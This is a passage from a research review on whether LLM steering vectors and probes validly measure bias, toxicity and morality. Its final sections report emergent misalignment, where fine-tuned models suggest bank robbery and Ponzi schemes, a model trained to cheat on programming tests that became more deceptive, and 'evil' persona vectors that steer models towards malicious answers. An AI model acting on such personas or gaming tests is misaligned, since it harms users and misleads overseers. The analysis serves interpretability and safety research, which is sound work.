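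Their gender vector came from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes. Their race vector came from pairs of texts with roughly the same content, one in African American Language and one in White Mainstream English. They checked each vector against a second one from a different collection, in which people wrote one text as themselves and another as a member of a different race. That collection also records the writers' gender.

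The gender vector did well. Its cosine with the second gender vector was between 0.86 and 0.97, although one was derived from text about people and the other from text they wrote. First names' scores on the vector also correlated 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of American babies given each name who are girls. In the credit task, steering Llama-3.1-8B from male towards female lowered its predictions of bad credit by 5.1 points. Stating the applicant's gender lowered them by only 0.7 points, but using the most strongly gendered first names lowered them by 4.3. Steering therefore revealed unequal treatment that stating the applicant's gender missed. It also barely changed how much weight the models gave to credit history and other relevant facts, which is good evidence of discriminant validity.

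Race was harder. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models convicted a Black defendant than a white one when the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The two steering columns give the change in convictions per unit of steering towards "Black".

| Model | Dialect in the prompt | Race stated in the prompt | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector | Cosine of the two vectors |
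|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 | 0.84 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| Saul-7B (a legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 | 0.58 |

The two vectors agree in sign while the two kinds of prompt sometimes don't, which Cyberey and colleagues see as a reason to trust steering over prompts. But in three of the four models, steering along the dialect vector raised convictions while the dialect itself slightly lowered them. They also report that the models often associated a text with a different group from the one in its label, and think this is probably why the two kinds of prompt conflict. It could also explain why the dialect and its vector had opposite effects, because their method weights texts by the model's own prediction of the group. If so, the vector represents speech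 that the model associates with Black people, rather than African American Language itself.

It is unclear what else varies with that guess. The paired texts have similar content but may differ in formality, spelling and apparent anger, any of which could make a defendant seem guiltier. A fair test would compare the race vector with vectors for informal and angry speech by white people. The second source doesn't remove the problem, because someone asked to write as a member of another race may well imitate a dialect.

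A little algebra shows how much room two proxies leave for disagreement. Let u and v be race vectors of length 1 with cosine c. Then v = cu + √(1 − c²) r, where r is perpendicular to u, and for small pushes

effect of v = c × (effect of u) + √(1 − c²) × (effect of r)

When c = 0.97, the highest value for gender, the leftover part r has a weight of 0.24. When c = 0.70, as for race in Qwen, its weight is 0.71, slightly more than the weight of the part the two vectors share. If r contains informality and the model treats informal speakers as less trustworthy, the two vectors can give very different measurements of "racial bias". In the admissions task, the two measurements for Llama even had opposite signs (−0.15 and 0.25), though both were close to zero. The large gap for Saul is less informative because its two vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

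A high score on the dialect vector supports a claim about how a model reacts to a way of speaking, which is a serious matter in a courtroom. It doesn't show that the model would treat two people who speak alike differently because of their race, and the results for stated race suggest otherwise.

Names are another common proxy, and *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) includes a useful control for them. Vectors from pairs of prompts with names from different racial groups could flip a model's approvals to denials. Vectors from pairs with two white names or two Black names were much shorter and much less effective. A name change alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, although names can also suggest a person's class or age.

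Researchers disagree about whether one race direction works across decisions. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found a set of race directions in Gemma using university admissions and applied it to hiring, where it cut their measure of bias from 7.28 to 2.67. Other transfers were weaker, and no transfer worked well in LLaMA 3.2, so they concluded that race representations are specific to the task. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) argues the opposite, because its vectors reduced unfairness on a second dataset in seven of eight combinations.

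The reductions in unfairness depended on how the researchers had changed each person's race in the training texts. Simply flipping the attribute gave vectors that reduced unfairness by 0.089 to 0.154 but lowered accuracy the most. Having a language model rewrite the text gave reductions of 0.018 to 0.088 with little or no loss of accuracy. The paper suggests that flipping creates unrealistic people, and that the vector encodes this unrealism along with race.

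### Questionnaires for sexism and racism

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz et al., 2025) gave 17 models established psychological questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared their scores with their behaviour. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women; for racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving house; and for morality, they gave advice on dilemmas.

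Most models answered about as consistently as people when the researchers rephrased the questions. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire.

The scores still correlated with one another in sensible ways. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), as people do. Models that endorsed authority more tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need protection (0.43), and those that endorsed fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With only 17 models, though, even the strongest of these correlations falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

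The scores did not predict behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so the models with the lowest scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Within a family of models, larger ones tended to have lower racism scores and give more unequal housing advice. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a letter doesn't.

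One task per construct is a narrow test of behaviour, and counting warm words is a debatable measure of sexism. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when extracting a "sexism" direction from a model's questionnaire answers. The direction could relate to other traits as expected, as Hsu and colleagues' personality directions did, and still be unrelated to the letters the model writes.

### Fairer scores without a bias direction

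An engineer may not care whether a direction represents bias, as long as adding it makes a model fairer. This is a good but limited argument. Siddique and colleagues' vectors outperformed a fairness instruction on seven of the eight kinds of bias in BBQ. They also lowered Mistral's score on a test of general knowledge by only 3.9 points, compared with 23.4 for retraining the model on the same examples. These results hold whether bias is one thing, eight things or a formative construct.

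Whether steering appears to work as intended depends on the score used. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social bias in models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into a usable one. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the raw models, as intended, but mainly suppressed irrelevant outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Overall bias scores did not show this difference.

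StereoSet's combined score can rise even when a model's preference for stereotypes doesn't change. Suppose a model has a language score of 90 and prefers the stereotype 60% of the time. Its combined score is 90 × 40/50 = 72. If steering makes irrelevant sentences less probable and raises the language score to 95, the combined score rises to 76, even though the model still prefers the stereotype 60% of the time.

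The items can also be flawed. One begins "My friend is from Norway", and a model that prefers "It's so cold there" to "They have so many beaches" counts as stereotyping Norwegians. A vector that made the model prefer the sentence about beaches would lower its stereotype score.

Anyone who wants fairer hiring should therefore test the steered model on hiring, using both applications that differ only in the applicant's group and a realistic pool of applicants to reveal unequal outcomes. If the vector passes, it is worth using, and a label such as "reduces the effect of names on interview decisions" would describe it better than "bias".

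## Toxicity: what the labels measure

Much of the research on toxicity directions relies on labels from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In 2017 Jigsaw launched the Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1. It also released large sets of labelled comments for public competitions. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

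According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run only until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February. But Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will stay in use after that, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions.

### A comment that makes people leave

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". A crude joke that everyone enjoys isn't toxic by this definition. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for annotators joined the two conditions with "or", so rudeness alone was enough and the labels cover more comments than the definition does.

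The part about leaving the discussion is also a prediction, and it might be wrong. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. This suggests that toxicity keeps some readers engaged, although people can keep scrolling after they stop taking part in the discussion.

Perspective also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks. Jigsaw defines each in a sentence but doesn't explain how they relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete. So it is unclear whether toxicity is supposed to be something these share (a reflective construct) or just the sum of them (a formative one).

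*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) compared toxicity and identity attack scores on a set of test sentences. Swearing without hate, abuse of individuals and reclaimed slurs tended to score high on toxicity and low on identity attack. Abuse of an individual is toxic by Jigsaw's definition, but swearing without hate and reclaimed slurs often aren't.

### Who decides what is toxic

Annotators disagree about toxicity in ways that correlate with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The more strongly participants endorsed racist beliefs on a questionnaire, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts (r = −0.51). Race itself mattered less. Black participants rated these posts 3.85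 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

More conservative participants tended to find African American English and swearing more offensive, and traditionalist participants also tended to find swearing more offensive. This study used only five posts per category, but a second study with 571 posts also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings for anti-Black posts. Changing the annotators can therefore change a toxicity direction even if the comments and the model stay the same.

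Sap and colleagues also compared people's ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs.

Hartmann and colleagues collect many other examples of bias in the scores. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and it misses hate that depends on background knowledge. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The scores therefore have both of the problems Messick describes, because they are affected by things other than toxicity and miss some of what is toxic. Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were, so outsiders can't tell whether the bias against dialect comes from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

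The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings used to test whether a model will continue them with toxic text. When researchers rescored it with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

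### What a probe learns from the labels

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained a linear probe on GPT-2's activations for 561,808 Jigsaw comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, a method that many later studies copied. It describes the resulting direction as "an aggregate of all the relevant signals" for classifying a text as toxic. This is a good description, and it doesn't imply that the signals have anything in common.

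In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Jigsaw comments and reached over 94% accuracy. In the first Jigsaw competition's dataset, only 15,294 of 159,571 comments are toxic, so a classifier that always answered "not toxic" would be right 90.4% of the time. If the test comments had the same proportion of toxic comments, the probes avoided a little over a third of that classifier's errors.

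Even 100% accuracy would only show that the probe had learned to predict the labels. Suppose annotators often marked harmless comments in African American English as toxic. A probe that reproduced this mistake would score higher on accuracy than one that corrected it. Testing on held-out comments doesn't help, because their labels contain the same mistake.

### How the evaluation can repeat the error

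Researchers usually test a toxicity direction by steering a model away from it and scoring the new text with Perspective or Detoxify. If the direction came from Jigsaw labels, the direction and the scores depend on similar judgements about what is toxic.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. A model writes 100 replies. Thirty contain friendly swearing, 20 contain abuse with swearing, 20 contain abuse in polite words, and 30 contain neither swearing nor abuse. A crude classifier flags every reply with a swearword, 50 in total. Steering then removes the swearing but leaves the abuse, so the classifier flags nothing. Toxicity appears to have fallen from 50% to zero, but the same 40 replies are still abusive.

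Detoxify's documentation warns that the classifier scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a steering example in which Mistral-7B continues the opening "So, I'm starting to think she's full". The unsteered model finished the phrase with a swearword, and the text scored 0.93. The steered model wrote "of it" instead and went on to complain about experts, and the text scored 0.0006. A lower score is reasonable because the second version is more polite, but a fall to almost zero is hard to justify when the text still says that the woman is talking nonsense.

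Sometimes a classifier provides the labels. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) had a model continue toxic comments and used Detoxify's classifier to label each continuation, counting scores of at least 0.5 as toxic. It then trained probes on those labels, so the probes could also learn Detoxify's mistakes.

The invented matrix of toxicity and negativity scores had the same problem of method variance, but here the test also uses the shared method. To find out whether steering has reduced toxicity itself, researchers need judges who don't share the labels' likely errors, such as people who rate abuse and swearing separately.

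### Toxic vectors and toxic subspaces

Several studies argue that toxicity needs more than one direction. Part of their evidence comes from a model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activation:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The weights m depend on the text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* searched for the vectors most similar to its probe direction and treated them as the source of toxic output. Duan and colleagues removed the 500 most toxic vectors, but the average toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They concluded that the remaining vectors can combine to produce toxic text.

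For example, in two dimensions, let the toxicity direction be (1, 0), and let two of the remaining vectors be (0.3, 0.95) and (0.3, −0.95). Each has a cosine of only about 0.3 with the toxicity direction, so a search for toxic vectors might miss both. But their sum is (0.6, 0), which points exactly along the toxicity direction.

However, toxicity is a single direction in this example, so deleting the component along (1, 0) from every vector would stop them from producing any toxicity. The experiment therefore shows that many parts of the network contribute to toxic output, not that toxicity has many dimensions. Removing 500 vectors also leaves more than 99% of the roughly 98,000 in GPT-2 Medium.

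Duan and colleagues' alternative is to remove a whole subspace, a set of directions, from the feed-forward blocks. They feed the model 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and extract the main directions of difference at each layer. They then translate each direction into words by finding the tokens it promotes most, and score it by

(number of top tokens on a list of bad words) / (number of top tokens)

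They keep the directions with high scores and summarise them with principal components. An earlier version of the work, *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), reports how many dimensions this gives. The table compares this approach with two others.

| Study | Dimensions found | Data used to find them | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, 2025 | 4 of 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium, 5 of 4,096 in GPT-J, 21 of 4,096 in OPT-6.7B, 45 of 4,096 in Mistral-7B | 500 sentence pairs and a list of bad words | Detoxify |
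| Singh and colleagues, 2026 | 1,024 in every model, fixed in advance | Toxic continuations of 2,000 prompts | Detoxify |
| Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025 | 3 to 8 SAE latents per layer | A sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms | Detoxify |

In the 2026 study, removing the subspace lowered Qwen3-8B's Detoxify toxicity score from 0.452 to 0.253, while removing a random subspace of the same size gave a score of 0.462. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The subspace is therefore related to what Detoxify measures, and damage to the model alone doesn't explain the drop.

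But the list of bad words makes this a search for profanity. A direction for veiled threats or polite racism would promote few words on the list, so the method would discard it. Duan and colleagues note that another signal, such as a classifier's scores, could replace the list. In GPT-2 Medium, the five highest-scoring directions came from different layers and had pairwise cosines close to 1. This is decent evidence that the layers share one direction, although some similarity is likely because the method selects directions that promote swearwords. "Swearing" would also be a better name for the shared direction than "toxicity".

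The other dimensions are less clearly about toxicity. One of GPT-J's promotes "Males" and "Females" along with sexual terms, and one of Mistral's promotes "biological". Removing them could make a model worse at discussing sex and gender. The number of dimensions depends on how much of the variation the researchers decide to keep, so the counts of 45 in Mistral and 5 in GPT-J don't measure how complex toxicity is in each model.

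### Gradients that point at words

Singh and colleagues object to methods that rely on offensive words, because toxicity often depends on context. They had models continue 2,000 prompts and used a classifier to score each complete continuation for toxicity. They called a token toxic if deleting it lowered the continuation's score by at least 0.5. For each toxic token, they computed the gradient, the change in the last layer's activation that would most quickly make that token more probable.

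This method depends on words more than it might appear to. If a linear map turns the activation h into scores wⱼ · h for every possible next token j, the gradient for a toxic token y is

w_y − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ

where pⱼ is the model's probability for token j. The gradient points from the model's average prediction towards the offensive token. The context affects which tokens count as toxic, but the subspace consists mostly of the output vectors for those tokens. A polite threat with no single decisive word would contribute nothing to it.

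The number of dimensions is no more informative here, because Singh and colleagues set it to 1,024, following earlier work, and GPT-2 Medium has only 1,024 dimensions. If the gradients span the whole space, removing a tenth of the "toxic" component multiplies every activation by 0.9. All the next-token scores shrink in proportion, so their order stays the same. Toxicity barely changed, falling from 54.3% to 53.9%. The choice of 1,024 explains this result better than Singh and colleagues' suggestion that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control. In Mistral-7B, where the subspace covers a quarter of the dimensions, toxicity fell from 50.4% to 31.4%.

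### Detoxification with sparse autoencoders

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for toxicity latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They gave the models a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms, noted which latents were active, and discarded those whose descriptions seemed irrelevant. Switching off the remaining latents lowered toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma.

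Steering away from a single latent worked better. It brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero, but at that steering strength almost all of the model's output was incoherent, leaving little text that could be toxic. The result for Gemma is more convincing because toxicity fell to 0.11 and the text stayed about as fluent as before. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma could still explain why slurs are harmful, with some of the offensive words censored.

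Feature splitting affected the results too. After steering, toxicity was 0.062 higher on average with a dictionary of 65,000 latents than with one of 16,000. Steering with the sum of the larger dictionary's toxic latents reduced the gap to 0.01. As with other pooled directions, this improvement doesn't show that the summed latents have anything in common.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of toxicity is narrow and misses hateful or extremist language. Their latents may be a good way to stop a model from swearing, which is useful in a chatbot for children, but they need further tests before anyone uses them to monitor hate speech.

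### Separate probes for separate kinds

*DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) does examine the subtypes separately, using probes trained on GPT-2 Large with Jigsaw's labels for insults, identity hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic comments. The table gives the cosines between the probes for the four named subtypes.

| | Insult | Identity hate | Obscenity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity hate | 0.44 | | |
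| Obscenity | 0.76 | 0.32 | |
| Threat | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The high similarity between insults and obscenity (0.76) may reflect overlapping examples as well as a similarity in how the model represents the two. Jigsaw's dataset has 16,326 insult and obscenity labels on only about 10,000 comments, so most of those comments have both. The threat probe had only 478 examples, and its top tokens included "ThumbnailImage" as well as "murdering", so the large difference between threats and the other two categories is probably partly noise.

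Cho and colleagues then retrained the probes with a penalty for similarity between their directions. The cosine between insults and threats fell from 0.25 to 0.02, but overall accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Different sets of directions can therefore fit the labels almost equally well, so the original cosines are weak evidence about how the model divides toxicity.

The probe for all toxicity promoted swearwords. The probe for identity hate promoted "gays", "homosexuals" and "Jews", which are names of groups rather than attacks on them. Steering a model away from the identity-hate direction might stop it from insulting these groups, but it might also stop it from mentioning them.

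Steering GPT-2 with five probes, choosing the most relevant one for each new token, lowered its toxicity from 0.42 to 0.09. A single probe lowered it to 0.22. Cho and colleagues also report improvements for rarer kinds of toxicity. These results suggest that a single direction misses part of what Perspective scores as toxic, although the two methods also set steering strength differently.

Some support for a linear representation of toxicity comes from outside Jigsaw's data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, with human judgements of whether each was toxic. Probes were more accurate on average in a model whose pretraining included toxic data (p = 0.0002). The model may have learned a better concept of toxicity, or just more of the vocabulary that goes with it. Comparing a ToxiGen direction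 with a Jigsaw one would help test convergent validity.

None of these studies tests whether a model's toxicity direction differs from a direction for profanity or negative sentiment. This is a serious gap, because a profanity direction could explain many of the results. A small experiment could test this by comparing a direction's scores on posts like two that Sap and colleagues used. One is a complaint about mosquito bites that contains a swearword, and the other politely states a preference for doctors who aren't Black. If a direction consistently scores posts like the first above posts like the second, it shouldn't be called a toxicity direction.

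## Morality and "evil": the case for a shared axis

Researchers studying harmfulness, bias and toxicity started with a category and looked for a direction that matched it. The strongest evidence that models themselves group different kinds of wrongdoing together comes from experiments that started with something much narrower, such as training a model to write insecure code.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

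In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had selected, and in 6% of answers to 48 that they had fixed in advance.

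In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect without code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Wrong advice on any of the eight subjects tested led to broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

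If a model represented each kind of wrong separately, we would have no obvious reason to expect training on bad car advice to make it suggest bank robbery. Something in the model connects the two, and the connection can't come from a researcher's contrast set, because the training data contained only car advice. This fits a reflective construct, in which changing one quantity changes many indicators.

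The grouping doesn't depend on safety training to refuse harmful requests, which was one possible explanation because companies train chatbots to avoid both. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had this safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Emergent misalignment may depend partly on style. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Misaligned models had also seemed to recover quickly after a little good training, but most of this recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

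### One direction in several models

Soligo and colleagues looked for the connection in 2025 by extracting a difference-in-means direction from a misaligned model's aligned and misaligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. This transfer between models is the most important result. It resembles the test of leaving out one kind of harm, because the direction worked on models it wasn't extracted from. But the same method also gave directions for specific kinds of misalignment, so the general direction doesn't fully account for misalignment.

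Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as a shared direction. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the activations along a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, far more overlap than expected by chance. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

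| Trained on | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so general damage doesn't explain the improvement. But the test used only nine prompts. The agreement between the rankings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Haseeb and Tahir extracted all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical copy had written. The rankings may therefore agree because of the shared method rather than a shared construct. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that the direction may encode the content or style of the answers.

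Nadaf found even closer agreement in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Three versions, trained on the same three subjects, showed activation shifts in nearly the same direction. An index of this agreement was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the model.

### The "toxic persona" latent

Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by how much their activity rose, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was latent 10, which they named "toxic persona". It is active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o with this latent made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better.

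The rise in this latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. That was partly inevitable, because the researchers had ranked latents by how much they rose in nine of those misaligned models. A better test came from a GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but the latent had become more active, which helped to predict the increase in deception that further tests found.

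The other nine latents make it harder to call the shared quantity wrongness. Several concern sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcasm in fiction. Their directions are more similar than those of random latents but not identical. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with the latent for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors.

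The fine-tuned models differed in a similar way. Those trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm latents and gave more absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to have a more active latent for understatement. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern from any single latent. An overall misalignment score therefore at least partly measures several things, even if they tend to rise together.

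*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar comparisons in four open models. Misaligned training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering an aligned model with a single latent made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

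Misaligned training also makes some latents less active. Vetter and colleagues found that it suppressed latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that increasing the activity of some of the latents that had fallen most could make misaligned models behave well again. Suppressing the same latents in the original model often caused only limited misalignment. If "helpful" and "evil" were two ends of one axis, steering should have worked about equally well in both directions.

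### The "evil" vector

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. The method requires only a plain-language description of the trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model answers questions under one prompt that encourages the trait and another that discourages it, and an AI judge discards answers that don't fit. The vector is the difference in the model's mean activations between the two sets of remaining answers.

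In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted such vectors from saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, and could extract an "evil" vector after only 0.22% of pretraining. This vector had a cosine of about 0.3 with the one from the end of pretraining, but it still steered the finished chat model towards evil answers. The model had therefore learned something relevant to evil from ordinary text, long before anyone trained it to behave well.

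The vector covers some kinds of evil better than others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted it from answers they had labeled using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, attacks by people whose pride has been hurt, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Wounded pride and idealism were rare at every stage of training, partly because of the prompts. In Messick's terms, this is construct underrepresentation. A monitor based on the vector might respond to a sadist but miss a fanatic who believes that a massacre is justified.

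The choice of text also affected which kinds of evil appeared. The researchers extracted evil vectors from descriptions of a character, from dialogue and from stories. Each vector raised evil scores on all three kinds of text, by an average of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, though one of the nine combinations was not statistically significant. As with the seven prompt types in Braun and colleagues' experiment, vectors could have similar steering effects even when they came from different examples of the concept.

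Discriminant validity is less clear. The vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during pretraining, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that they are intertwined. Later training partly separated them. The first stage of chat training suppressed only impoliteness, while evil fell in the next stage, which trained the model to favour some answers over others.

### Wrongness or a kind of speaker

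The shared axis might encode what kind of person is speaking rather than whether something is wrong, and all of these results are compatible with that reading. A language model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, and those who recommend robbing a bank may also give reckless advice about brakes. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains emergent misalignment in this way, on the grounds that models pick up patterns of behaviour from text and can start to act like different types of people.

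One of Betley and colleagues' experiments seems to support this. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. But giving insecure code to a teacher who asked for it isn't wrong, so we would expect the same result if the axis represented wrongness. The finding also may not generalize. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version.

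Nadaf designed a more direct test, in which Qwen read each response twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. The response was identical both times, so the difference between the activations could come only from the description. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised these differences with a four-dimensional subspace. The subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random subspaces would have an overlap of 0.0008.

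Removing this speaker subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Adding the speaker subspace to the original model raised misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%. Nadaf had generated the responses under a neutral prompt, so the subspace did not come from a contrast between right and wrong answers.

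The result makes the speaker reading more plausible, but it doesn't rule out the wrongness reading. "Reckless" is a moral criticism, and the model may represent a reckless speaker partly through a general idea of badness. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which suggests the intervention might block any kind of bad adviser. Removing it after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Writing style isn't a full explanation, because only about 18% of the shared speaker subspace lay within a subspace for style.

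Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, also argue that character matters more than wrong content. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers from an assistant instructed to be evil. Models trained on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice showed almost no misalignment, while those trained on the evil assistant's answers showed much more. But an evil assistant also writes more openly malicious answers, so the comparison changes both character and content.

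To separate the two readings, researchers could compare texts such as a judge's sober account of a murder and a villain's pancake recipe. The judge's account should score higher if the axis represents wrongness rather than bad speakers, and lower if the reverse is true. The texts that most activate the toxic persona latent favour the second reading, since they are usually quotations from disreputable characters. If that reading is right, the axis could be useful for detecting a change in a chatbot's character but poor at detecting wrongdoing in a polite email.

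### One morality or several

Psychologists disagree about whether human morality has a single basis. Moral foundations theory divides it into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. Schein and Gray's theory of dyadic morality holds that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm. Studies of people often find several correlated dimensions, which both sides can cite as support.

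Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for the six foundations in the small model OLMo-2 1B by training a probe for each foundation and comparing the directions. Each foundation had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Two further sets of probes tested whether the method itself would create a common component.

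| Six concepts | Comparison text | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | A matched partner for each sentence | 0.26 |
| Non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic | A matched partner for each sentence | 0.013 |
| Non-moral concepts | One shared set of neutral sentences | 0.53 |

In the last row, a shared comparison group made unrelated directions look alike. The moral directions did not have this problem, yet they still partly overlapped. If they all share one component and nothing else, a cosine of 0.26 means that this component is about 0.6 times as long as the part specific to each foundation.

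The cosine similarity also depended on training. With random initial weights, it averaged 0.06 and the probes performed at chance, unlike the harmfulness probes that already worked in an untrained network. The average rose to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then declined slowly.

But the non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) are an easy comparison, because nobody would expect tense and formality, for example, to have much in common. Six kinds of unpleasant event or six emotions would be a better comparison, because each set forms one family, as the moral foundations do. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotion rather than morality. It could also mark any sentence about a moral matter, in which case a heroic rescue might score as high as a murder.

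The cosines give little support to the idea that everything reduces to harm. If it did, the direction for care and harm should have the highest average cosine with the other five. At layer 7, its average was 0.23, the lowest of any foundation, compared with 0.29 for loyalty and authority. The differences are small, and Schein and Gray's idea of harm is broader than this foundation, so the result is only weak evidence against their theory.

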